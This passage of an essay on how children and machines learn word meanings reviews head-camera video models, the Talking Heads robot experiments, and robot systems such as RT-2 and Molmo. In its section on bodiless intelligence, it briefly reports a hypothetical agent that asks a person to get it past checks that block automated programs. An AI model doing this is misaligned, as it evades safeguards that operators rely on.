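| Trained on S's frames and utterances | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with the pairings shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with an untrained vision network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Classifier trained on labelled pictures | 81.6% | 90.7% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The shuffled model had the same frames and the same words, so its drop to chance shows that the original learned from which frames and words occurred together. The result for the untrained vision network shows how much the model depended on visual learning without words. On S's own frames, the original model came close to CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images, although CLIP's score also suggests that some of the frames are hard for anyone to label. Vong and Lake mention "floor" and "hand" as ambiguous categories.

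The model did much worse on new objects. It was right more than half the time for only 16 of the 64 kinds, though it beat chance on another 42. Some of the words were rare in the recordings, such as "kayak", which had three examples compared with 481 for "ball".

### What a direct label is worth

Vong and colleagues also compared learning from natural speech with learning from direct labels. They trained classifiers on hand-labelled frames, and one given only 1 per cent of the labels scored 65.9 per cent, slightly better than their model. By comparing the numbers of examples, they estimated that one directly labelled frame is worth at least seven natural utterances.

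This is probably the closest available measure of how much overheard speech it takes to match a given amount of pointing, but it is rough. The labelled frames came from the same collection as the test frames, which favours the labels. However, a label only links a word to a whole frame, while a parent who points also shows the child which part of the scene to look at.

The model's worst mistake, which pointing could have prevented, was matching "hand" to pictures of sand. S's hands must have been in view much of the time, but people mostly said "hand" when S was playing in the sand.

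As with the blind participants' "hippo", we can call this a mistake only because we take the word to refer to what it referred to for other speakers, here S's parents. Harnad could add that the model's "hand" is badly grounded, since the model doesn't reliably match the word to hands.

Even a correct answer doesn't show that the model has linked the word to the right object, because the model chooses a whole frame. It could get "crib" right by recognising the bedroom. Vong and colleagues mapped which parts of an image contributed most to a match. For "ball" and "car", these were usually the ball and the car, but for "cat" and "paper" they were sometimes elsewhere in the image.

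### Two more children

One child might be unusual, so Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with all three SAYCam children. This time software transcribed about 500 hours of video, producing 266,000 utterances. Switching from human to automatic transcripts of S's original videos lowered the score on the 22 categories from 61.6 to 56.9 per cent. Training on about three and a half times as much of S's video raised it only to 63.2 per cent.

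They then trained a separate model on each child's recordings and tested it on 41 categories using frames from the same child's videos. The best scores were 51 per cent for S, 49 for Y and 43 for A, with chance again at 25. So the method works for more than one child, but not equally well.

After watching some of the videos, Vong and Lake suggested that the model learned less from A's because they often showed both parents discussing something unrelated to what was in view. The amount of speech can't be the reason, since A's and Y's recordings each contain about 427,000 words. In the videos set aside for monitoring the training, Vong and Lake also counted the utterances that passed the same CLIP threshold of 0.24 when paired with one random frame. The share was 13.5 per cent for S, 10.0 for Y and 9.9 for A. By that measure, A's parents talked about what was in view as often as Y's did, which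 doesn't fit their explanation so well. But the sample was small, and A's test frames may have been harder.

### Seeing everything once

These models also went through their recordings in shuffled order many times, up to 400 in the original study. J. S. Bowers (2025) argued that this makes it impossible to draw conclusions about children, who live through each day once. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* by feeding models S's video in the order S had experienced it.

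When the model went through the video once with almost no review, it scored 27.5 per cent on the 22 categories, barely above chance. More review of stored frames and utterances raised the score to 36.4. Jiang and colleagues then divided the video into events of about three minutes and had the model learn from frames alone as well as from frames paired with utterances, which raised the score to 43.4. When they ran the original method themselves, with shuffled and repeated data, it scored 57.3.

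Bowers was therefore right that the repetition matters a great deal. Models can learn something from the stream in order, but the best one needed a store that could hold about 60 per cent of it. With a store that held 12 per cent, it did only about one point better than plain review. Children do remember past events, but presumably not in this much detail.

### Near chance on infants' video

*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, reached a much less encouraging result. The researchers compared models trained on BabyView with models trained on similar amounts of other material, including captioned photographs. One kind of model learned to give matching images and text similar representations, much like Vong and colleagues' model, and the other learned to write captions.

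They first measured how well words and pictures matched in each collection. They computed the CLIP similarity of the real pairs and of shuffled pairs, then rated the difference between the two sets of scores from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The captioned photographs scored 0.916. The infants' video scored 0.012, so by this measure its real pairs were almost indistinguishable from shuffled ones.

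The test had about 3,700 two-choice questions on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of sentence. The researchers also trained models on captioned photographs after giving some photographs the wrong captions.

| Training material | Model that pulls pairs together | Model that writes captions |
|---|---|---|
| Captioned photographs | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| A quarter of captions wrong | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| Half wrong | 64.6% | 55.3% |
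| Three-quarters wrong | 61.2% | 50.9% |
| All wrong | 48.8% | 49.4% |
| Infants' video | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the match between words and pictures drives learning. The table supports this, but its first column also shows that a model lost only about five points when three in four captions were wrong. If infants' video were harder to learn from only because good moments are rare, we might expect a model trained on it to do better than 53.6 per cent. The good moments are probably worse examples as well. A caption describes a photograph that somebody framed, while "Don't bite your toys" goes with a blurred view of a floor with toys on it.

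Children can hear many utterances that closely match what they see, even if such matches are a small share of the speech they hear. Vong and colleagues cite estimates that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. At about five words to an utterance, a child would hear roughly 140 to 480 closely matching utterances a day if one in eight matched.

### Do the two findings conflict?

The scores look contradictory, but the tests differ in several ways. Vong and colleagues used 22 common categories, and the pictures came from the home where the model had "lived". Lin and colleagues drew words from each model's own training vocabulary, rare ones included, and an image generator made the pictures, some of them as cartoons. The chance levels differ too. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, the share it knows is (score − chance) ÷ (100 − chance), which puts the results on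 one scale:

| Training material | Test | Score | Chance | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One child's video | 22 categories, the child's own frames | 61.6% | 25% | 49% |
| One child's video | 64 kinds of new object | 34.7% | 25% | 13% |
| Many children's video | Nouns, generated pictures | 52.0% | 50% | 4% |
| Captioned photographs | Nouns, generated pictures | 77.5% | 50% | 55% |

Most of the difference appears within Vong and colleagues' own results, between familiar frames and new pictures. The second and third rows differ only slightly, and rarer words and odder pictures might account for that remaining difference. So the findings mostly agree that a model of this kind can learn what people in one house call the things there, but learns much less about what those words apply to elsewhere. Ana would be in a similar position if she could recognise every quince on Tom's tree but not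 a quince in a shop.

The training material may also matter. S's model was trained on repeated views of the same few balls and the same stairs, whereas BabyView combines recordings from many homes. That variety evidently didn't help with new pictures, though one might expect it to. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that pairing words with single frames may hide matches that video would reveal, and that larger models might do better. The obvious next experiment is to train their models on one child's recordings and test them on frames from that child's home.

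Vong and colleagues conclude that association can get word learning started without strong built-in constraints, while Lin and colleagues conclude that current methods fail to use the signal that infants use. Both could be right, since association could provide a start that works only for familiar objects, and much of word learning would then need another explanation.

### Finding the objects first

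One candidate for that something else is the whole-object bias. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, built a version of it into a model called BabyMind. They point out that a model learning from S's video faces two uncertainties about a word: when the thing it names comes into view, and where in the frame it is. BabyMind handles them as follows:

1. A general-purpose program outlines the separate objects in several frames from around the time of the utterance.
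2. BabyMind links outlines that look alike across the frames, so that a cup remains one cup as it moves.
3. It matches the utterance to the tracked objects, giving most weight to the best fit, and allows for the possibility that none of them fits.
4. It adjusts its embedding of the whole frame towards that of the best-fitting object.

The test used 15 of the 22 categories, chosen so that they don't overlap. BabyMind scored 72.8 per cent, compared with 70.2 for the original method. Without the matching to objects, it scored 70.3, so the gain came from the matching. The words that improved included those for things that are often small or half hidden. "Basket" rose from 29 to 42 per cent, "foot" from 26 to 39, and "hand" from 23 to 31. But "ball" fell from 86 to 75. The researchers report a single training run for each model, so chance may account for part of the overall gain. BabyMind also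 had help from a ready-made outlining program, which S's video didn't supply.

Pal and colleagues added two other constraints to a model that learns to write captions. The first makes the model divide the weight of each content word in speech such as "are you hungry? there's the ball" among 12 regions of the image, though one version can also assign a word to "nothing". The second, a form of mutual exclusivity, limits how much weight any one region can receive. Without it, the model links words to things that are always in view, such as hands and the floor, when those words belong elsewhere.

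On four-way choices among S's frames, the plain captioning model scored 32.4 per cent. Forcing it to match every word to some region lowered the score to 28.1. Letting words match nothing raised it to 41.5, and adding the limit raised it to 48.7. These scores aren't comparable with the 61.6 per cent above, because the test frames differ and the vision network had already learned from images outside the child's video. They do suggest that it helps a learner to know that most words don't name anything present. Pointing also helps with this, because it marks the words that do.

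### What the camera leaves out

A head camera records what was in front of a child, but a model trained on the recording can't act on any of it. S could pick up the ball, squeeze it, drop it and look to see who noticed. The recordings also contain no touch, taste or smell. The models discussed here learn from written transcripts, so they miss the stress a parent puts on a new word, and from still frames, which probably makes verbs harder to learn.

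The video captures only part of the social exchange. A parent's pointing hand may appear in it, but the training doesn't identify the gesture as a signal, and the camera doesn't show where the child is looking. Lin and colleagues list gaze, pointing and joint attention among the cues that better models may need, along with a way of connecting words to actions and their effects.

These omissions make it hard to say that the models learned by association alone. As Vong and colleagues acknowledge, the child's actions, attention and social engagement helped produce the data. When S picked up a ball, the ball filled the frame and a parent who saw this was more likely to say "ball", so the model benefited from S's choice.

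The failures are equally hard to interpret as failures of association, because an infant associates words with much more than video frames. S might have learned "hand" when somebody took hold of S's hand and said the word. A child who calls sand "hand" can also be corrected.

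## Robots that learn words by pointing and acting

Unlike a model trained on a head camera's recordings, a robot can reach for and point to things, and a person can correct it. Experiments with robots therefore help show whether acting and live correction teach a learner anything that watching doesn't.

### The guessing game

The computer scientist Luc Steels designed the best-known of these experiments, the Talking Heads. Each robot was a camera that could turn and zoom, facing a white board with coloured shapes on it. The learners were agents, programs that travelled over the internet between robots in Paris, Brussels, Tokyo and other cities. They started without any words or categories and learned by playing a guessing game in pairs. Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, describe how it works:

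1. Both cameras look at the same part of the board. Each agent's software divides its image into objects and measures the position, size and colour of each.
2. One agent, the speaker, chooses an object.
3. The speaker looks for a category that fits this object and none of the others in view. If it has none, it creates one, for example by dividing a scale of measurement in two.
4. It utters the word it associates most strongly with that category, or makes up a word if it has none.
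5. The other agent, the hearer, works out which object the word fits and points to it by turning its camera and zooming in.
6. If this is the right object, both agents raise the score of the association they used and lower the scores of its rivals. If it isn't, they lower the score of the association they used. The speaker then points to the object it had chosen, and the hearer guesses what the word might mean and stores the guess.

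Suppose the board shows two grey shapes. Each measurement runs from 0 to 1, and both agents divide each scale at 0.5:

| | Distance from the left | Height | Greyness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Rectangle | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.33 |

The speaker chooses the triangle. Greyness doesn't distinguish it from the rectangle, but the triangle is low and on the left, and the rectangle is neither. The agents prefer the more noticeable difference, which here is height. The speaker has two words for "low", "lu" with a score of 0.6 and "bomida" with 0.4, so it says "lu". The hearer associates "lu" with "left". Only the triangle is on the left, so the hearer points to it and the game succeeds, even though the two agents use the word for different features.

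In the next game the board shows a triangle at the bottom left and a circle at the top left. The speaker chooses the triangle and says "lu" again, but now both objects are on the left, so the hearer can't tell which one to point to. The speaker points to the triangle. The hearer finds that being low sets it apart, and stores "low" as a second possible meaning. In a third game with the same scene, only "low" picks out a single object, so the hearer uses that. If scores change by 0.1 and new associations start at 0.5, they develop like this:

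| | Speaker: "lu" = low | Speaker: "bomida" = low | Hearer: "lu" = left | Hearer: "lu" = low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | none |
| After game 1 (success) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | none |
| After game 2 (failure) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After game 3 (success) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The agents face the qua problem, and they solve it by encountering scenes in which the possible meanings pick out different objects. In the experiment, some agents used "bozopite" for things with a large area and others for wide things. They usually understood each other, because large things tend to be wide. One meaning prevailed only after the agents had seen enough objects that were large or wide but not both.

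The first run lasted four months in the summer of 1999. Nearly 2,000 agents played 400,000 games and created about 8,000 words. Some 100 of these came into general use, for features such as left, green and large. A shared vocabulary appeared within days and persisted despite technical failures and the constant arrival of new agents. Members of the public could teach the agents words through a website, so the vocabulary wasn't entirely the agents' own.

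### What pointing and correction contributed

Steels and colleagues found that the agents needed reliable pointing. At times the cameras shifted, so agents pointed to the wrong places, and these errors destroyed the vocabulary. In a simulation with 20 agents and 10 meanings, no shared vocabulary formed while pointing was very unreliable. One formed after the researchers made pointing reliable, and the agents still understood each other almost as well when it was made unreliable again.

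The simulation suggests that a group needs pointing to establish its words but not to keep them. This doesn't quite fit what happened on the real boards, where bad pointing ruined an existing vocabulary. That may be because new agents kept joining the public experiment and still had to learn the words.

Steels and colleagues also concluded that agents must test whether a word works in order to reach agreement, because if they only keep statistics on which words go with which meanings, nothing pushes them towards the same word. But in other researchers' simulations, agents built a shared vocabulary without any correction, using a form of cross-situational learning. The students who learned invented words by comparing trials weren't corrected either, though their task was easier because the experimenters had already settled what each word named. So correction is useful, especially to a group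 that is still inventing its words, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

### What the designers supplied

The agents began without words, but their programmers had given each of them the script of the game, including when to speak, when to point and what to do after a mistake. The software also divided every scene into objects, which served the same purpose as a whole-object bias. All the agents had the same kinds of sensor, formed categories in the same way and recognised each other's words perfectly. Even so, they couldn't agree on a vocabulary if there were too many possible meanings, and they had great difficulty if they met only complicated scenes.

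This is much what Wittgenstein would have expected. An agent that hears "lu" for the first time already knows that it is a word and that words in this game pick out objects by their features. It is like someone who knows the rules of chess and only has to learn what the king looks like. Steels and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how such a shared script could arise.

But the experiment also shows that a little preparation can be enough. The agents had no earlier language and no representation of what other agents think. They followed a procedure without understanding why it worked. This gives some support to the lean view of infant pointing, which doesn't assume that infants understand other people's minds.

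Steels and colleagues also disagree with Harnad, whom they take to hold that learners acquire categories before and independently of language. Their agents formed categories while learning words and favoured those whose words had succeeded in communication. Harnad could reply that the agents still relied on their cameras for grounding.

### A name for a thing or for a view of it

Words like "left" or "green" were enough to pick out the shapes on the board, so the shapes didn't need names of their own. Loetzsch's *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots* studied humanoid robots in an office with toys in front of them. They played a similar game, in which one robot named a toy, the other pointed to its guess, and the first pointed to the right toy if the guess was wrong. In some of these experiments, the robots had to give each toy its own name.

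For this, a robot must recognise the same toy when it looks different. Loetzsch found that similarity alone was not enough, because a toy lying on its side may look more like another toy than like itself standing up. It helped if the robots also used what they had seen happen to an object. A robot that watches a toy fall over can treat both views as the same toy.

Quine asked what makes "gavagai" a word for rabbits and not for rabbit stages. A robot that attached names to views would have a vocabulary rather like words for rabbit stages. Watching objects over time solved this problem, and no amount of pointing at single moments would have. Quine could still redescribe the robot's "toy" as a word for a series of stages, but a robot that names views behaves differently from one that names objects it has watched over time.

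Loetzsch also found that the usual methods worked poorly with large vocabularies and with real camera images. In these methods, a word's possible meanings are fixed and compete with each other. Two robots that look at a toy from different places record different colours and shapes, so they rarely store the same meaning. Loetzsch's alternative links a word loosely to many features and strengthens or weakens each link as the robots use the word.

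A related problem arose in the Talking Heads experiment, where two cameras stood about a metre apart. An object near the middle could be on the left for one agent and on the right for the other, so the agents could link a word to the same category and still use it to pick out different objects. As on Twin Earth, the word's reference depends partly on where its user is.

### Words that involve movement

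Roy (2005), in *Grounding words in perception and action*, reviewed systems that connected words to sensors and movement. One of them, CELL, learned from recordings of six mothers playing with babies who couldn't yet talk, paired with a robot's video of the same toys. It received sound, not text, so it had to find the words in the stream of speech:

1. It kept the last five utterances, together with the shapes that were in view.
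2. It looked for a stretch of sound that recurred with a similar shape, such as "ball" with something round.
3. It discarded coincidences, such as a mother repeating "yeah" while holding a toy dog, by keeping only sounds and shapes that were good predictors of each other.

It learned "ball", "shoe" and "truck", and "ruf-ruf" for dogs. When the researchers removed the pictures, its accuracy at finding words in the speech fell by more than half. A text-only model doesn't have to work out where words begin and end, because writers put spaces between them.

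CELL only watched, but some of the other systems in Roy's review acted. One program recognised "pick up" in videos from the order of events: the table supports the block, then the hand touches it, holds it and supports it. This description can't easily distinguish pushing from shoving, because the order of events is the same. Another program, which controlled a simulated arm, stored both verbs as one movement with different settings for force or speed. A person watching could probably see the difference in speed, but might have to guess at the force.

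A word's reference can also depend on what someone is about to do. Roy points out that "behind the couch" covers a different area if we tell a robot vacuum cleaner to clean there than if we tell it to hide there. Roy also built a robot arm, Ripley, that could find "the heavy one" by lifting things, when it could only have guessed by looking. Roy hoped that such machines would eventually check their own beliefs about the world, as Ana can check whether a quince is hard by biting it.

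### A teacher, a posture and a dax

Around 2000, Steels and the roboticist Frédéric Kaplan taught names to AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony. A person showed it a few things, including a red ball, said their names, asked it what they were and told it whether it was right. The robot learned better this way than from unguided exposure, and when a program sorted its camera images without a teacher, the groups didn't correspond well to the words. A ball looks different in different light and from different angles, and hearing the same name each time helps the learner group these views. The teacher also controlled what the robot saw, and neither of these benefits required the robot to do much.

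Anthony Morse and colleagues found a more direct role for the body in 2015, using a child-sized robot called iCub. The robot repeatedly saw one toy on its left and another on its right. Then the toys disappeared, and it heard a name while facing one of the empty places. Later it matched the name to the toy that had been there. The robot's program linked the name to the toy through posture, because the robot had held the same posture when it saw the toy and when it heard the name. A change of posture, such as from sitting to standing, disrupted the link. Infants in similar experiments behaved in much the same way.

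This supports the simple explanation of Baldwin's bucket experiment, that a child links a word with a place and the place with a toy. It shows that the body can help a learner remember which thing went with which word. But the name had nothing to do with posture, and a program without a body could track places in another way, such as with coordinates.

In 2021, Felix Hill and colleagues at DeepMind reported that an agent in a simulated room could learn a name from one exposure. After it saw an unfamiliar object and was told "This is a dax", it could follow an instruction to put the dax on the bed. It had first practised learning new names in a great many rooms, so this was another case in which the learner was prepared in advance for a new word. Large vision-language models can now do something similar, without specific training for it, when a prompt includes a picture with a made-up name.

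A much simpler method also learns quickly. Kennington and Schlangen (2025), in *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?*, describe a robot that often learned a word from a single use, with several camera images of the object. Each word has its own small program, a classifier, which estimates how well an object fits the word. For a phrase, the system multiplies the estimates and picks the object with the highest result. Here is an example with invented numbers for "the red box":

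| Object | "red" | "box" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red box | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Red ball | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Blue box | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

If somebody takes the red box away, the same rule picks the red ball. A system that always chooses the best candidate will look competent as long as the target is present.

### Vocabulary first, body later

Current robots mostly learn in the opposite order from the one Harnad recommended. Google's RT-2, from 2023, began as a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web. Google then trained it on recordings of robot arms carrying out instructions, so that it could turn an instruction and a camera image into numbers that control an arm. In one demonstration, the robot moved a drinks can to a picture of Taylor Swift, who didn't appear in the recordings. It had learned her name from the web, and the recordings had only taught it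 to move things.

Training on such recordings is closer to watching than to acting, because it rewards the model for copying a movement and not for getting the can to the right place. Developers have begun to train on outcomes as well. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot model on its own successes and failures, and on corrections from people who took over when it went wrong. The company reported fewer failures than with copying alone, but the gains were in tasks such as making coffee and assembling boxes, so they are weak evidence about whether the robot understood the word "box" any better.

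Other developers have collected examples of people pointing. For Molmo, a vision-language model released in 2024 by the Allen Institute for AI, people marked points in photographs and described what they were pointing to, and the model learned from more than two million examples. It can answer a question such as "where are the mugs?" with positions in the image, which a robot can then use to reach for the mugs. Similar models now guide many robots.

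### "This one" and "that one"

Unlike "mug", the phrase "this one" refers to different things depending on where the speaker is. *You Prefer This One, I Prefer Yours* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can choose such phrases correctly. Pictures showed a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table with four objects on it. Participants took the part of one child and chose which of four messages fitted the picture, such as "I prefer this one" or "You prefer that one". People could see from the children's gaze which object was meant. For the models, a green square marked the object, and a text identified the speaker and whose preference it was.

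| Choice | People | Best of seven models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the object | near 100% | near 100% | 25% |
| "mine" or "yours" | 93% | 88% | 25% |
| "this one" or "that one" | 83% | 69% | 25% |

People found "this" and "that" difficult too, probably because nearness is a matter of degree. Prompting the models to consider who was speaking and how far away the object was brought their scores with "mine" and "yours" close to people's. Their scores with "this" and "that" improved less, mainly because the models got better at telling whose preference it was. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the exact gap is probably out of date.

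The experiment tested how models choose these words when they already know which object is meant, whereas a listener has to find the object. Deichler (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Communication in Embodied Agents*, recorded people's speech, gaze and movements while they talked about things around them, some in virtual reality and some wearing smart glasses. Leading vision-language models often failed to find what a speaker meant by "that one" or "it". But when an explicit description replaced the vague phrase, even simple object detectors found the right object. The models could detect the objects well enough but lacked a way to tell which one the speaker meant.

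Naming objects was easier for these models than following a conversation about them. Wittgenstein and Tomasello both thought that pointing depends on what people are doing together, and Deichler's result fits that view.

Deichler also trained virtual characters to point. Some learned to imitate recordings of people, while others practised by trial and error, with rewards for pointing accurately and moving naturally. In a test, people were better at identifying the target when the character had practised. Acting did help here, but the improvement was in the gesture itself.

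### The claim that a body is unnecessary

Ma and Narayanan define an intelligent agent as one that is motivated, makes predictions, understands causes and learns from experience. They argue that all of these except prediction require grounding, because an agent must tell good outcomes from bad ones and find out what its actions change. They cite language models as evidence that prediction doesn't require it. They also hold that a program can have grounding without a body, so they conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not a body.

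Ma and Narayanan imagine asking their online agent to earn money. It sells code, compares the earnings from each method, and asks a cooperative person to transfer money and get past checks that block automated programs. Similar agents now exist. They concede that artificial intelligence would probably arise first in machines with bodies, but this concedes more than necessary, since the most capable systems of 2026 work mainly with text, images and software.

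Their argument seems right about intelligence as they define it, but it doesn't settle what the agent's words refer to. To find out whether some quinces are ripe, the agent has to look at someone's photographs or ask its human helper, so it is in much the same position as Ana's brother on the phone. Ma and Narayanan also concede that having a body may be the only practical way to gain an intuitive grasp of the physical world, though they don't think intelligence requires one.

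### Picking the right object and referring to it

A robot that hands over the ball someone asked for shows what Marconi called referential competence, but its word "ball" may still not refer to anything. In the first game above, the hearer pointed to the right object although it had the wrong feature in mind. A supermarket scanner identifies products more reliably than people do, yet few would say that its beep refers to a tin of soup. A mistake doesn't show that a word lacks reference either, since Ana's "quince" still referred to quinces when she used it for a pear.

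AIBO's "ball" and RT-2's "can" were English words before any robot used them. If they refer to things when a robot uses them, the simplest explanation is that the robot inherited their reference from people, as a text-only model might. A robot that can also find the ball has an ability the text-only model lacks.

The Talking Heads are a better test because the agents made up many of their words, such as "bozopite", so if those words came to refer to anything, it must have been through the games. On the account that Coelho Mollo and Millière defend, this could have happened. An agent's category for low objects carries information about their height, and the agent keeps using it because it has helped pairs of agents single out the same object. An agent that used "lu" for the highest shape on the board would be making a mistake by the group's own standard. The agents are also connected more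 directly to the things their words are for than a language model whose training depends on which answers people prefer.

Harnad would still object, because Steels's agents couldn't combine their words into sentences in this experiment. They sometimes used one word for two features at once, but no part of the word stood for either feature. They could name things successfully, but they lacked the system of sentences that Harnad thought names need. A robot built on a vision-language model can produce sentences and has a camera, so it comes closer to meeting his conditions than any of the earlier machines did.

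For words such as "left" and "ball", a learner can get the same information without acting, from labelled pictures or by watching other people play the game, and being corrected mostly speeds up the learning. Acting matters more for "heavy", "ripe" and "shove", because lifting, squeezing or pushing something gives a learner evidence that pictures supply only indirectly. Even so, someone who has never lifted a stone can ask which one is heavy and mean the same thing by the word as people who have.
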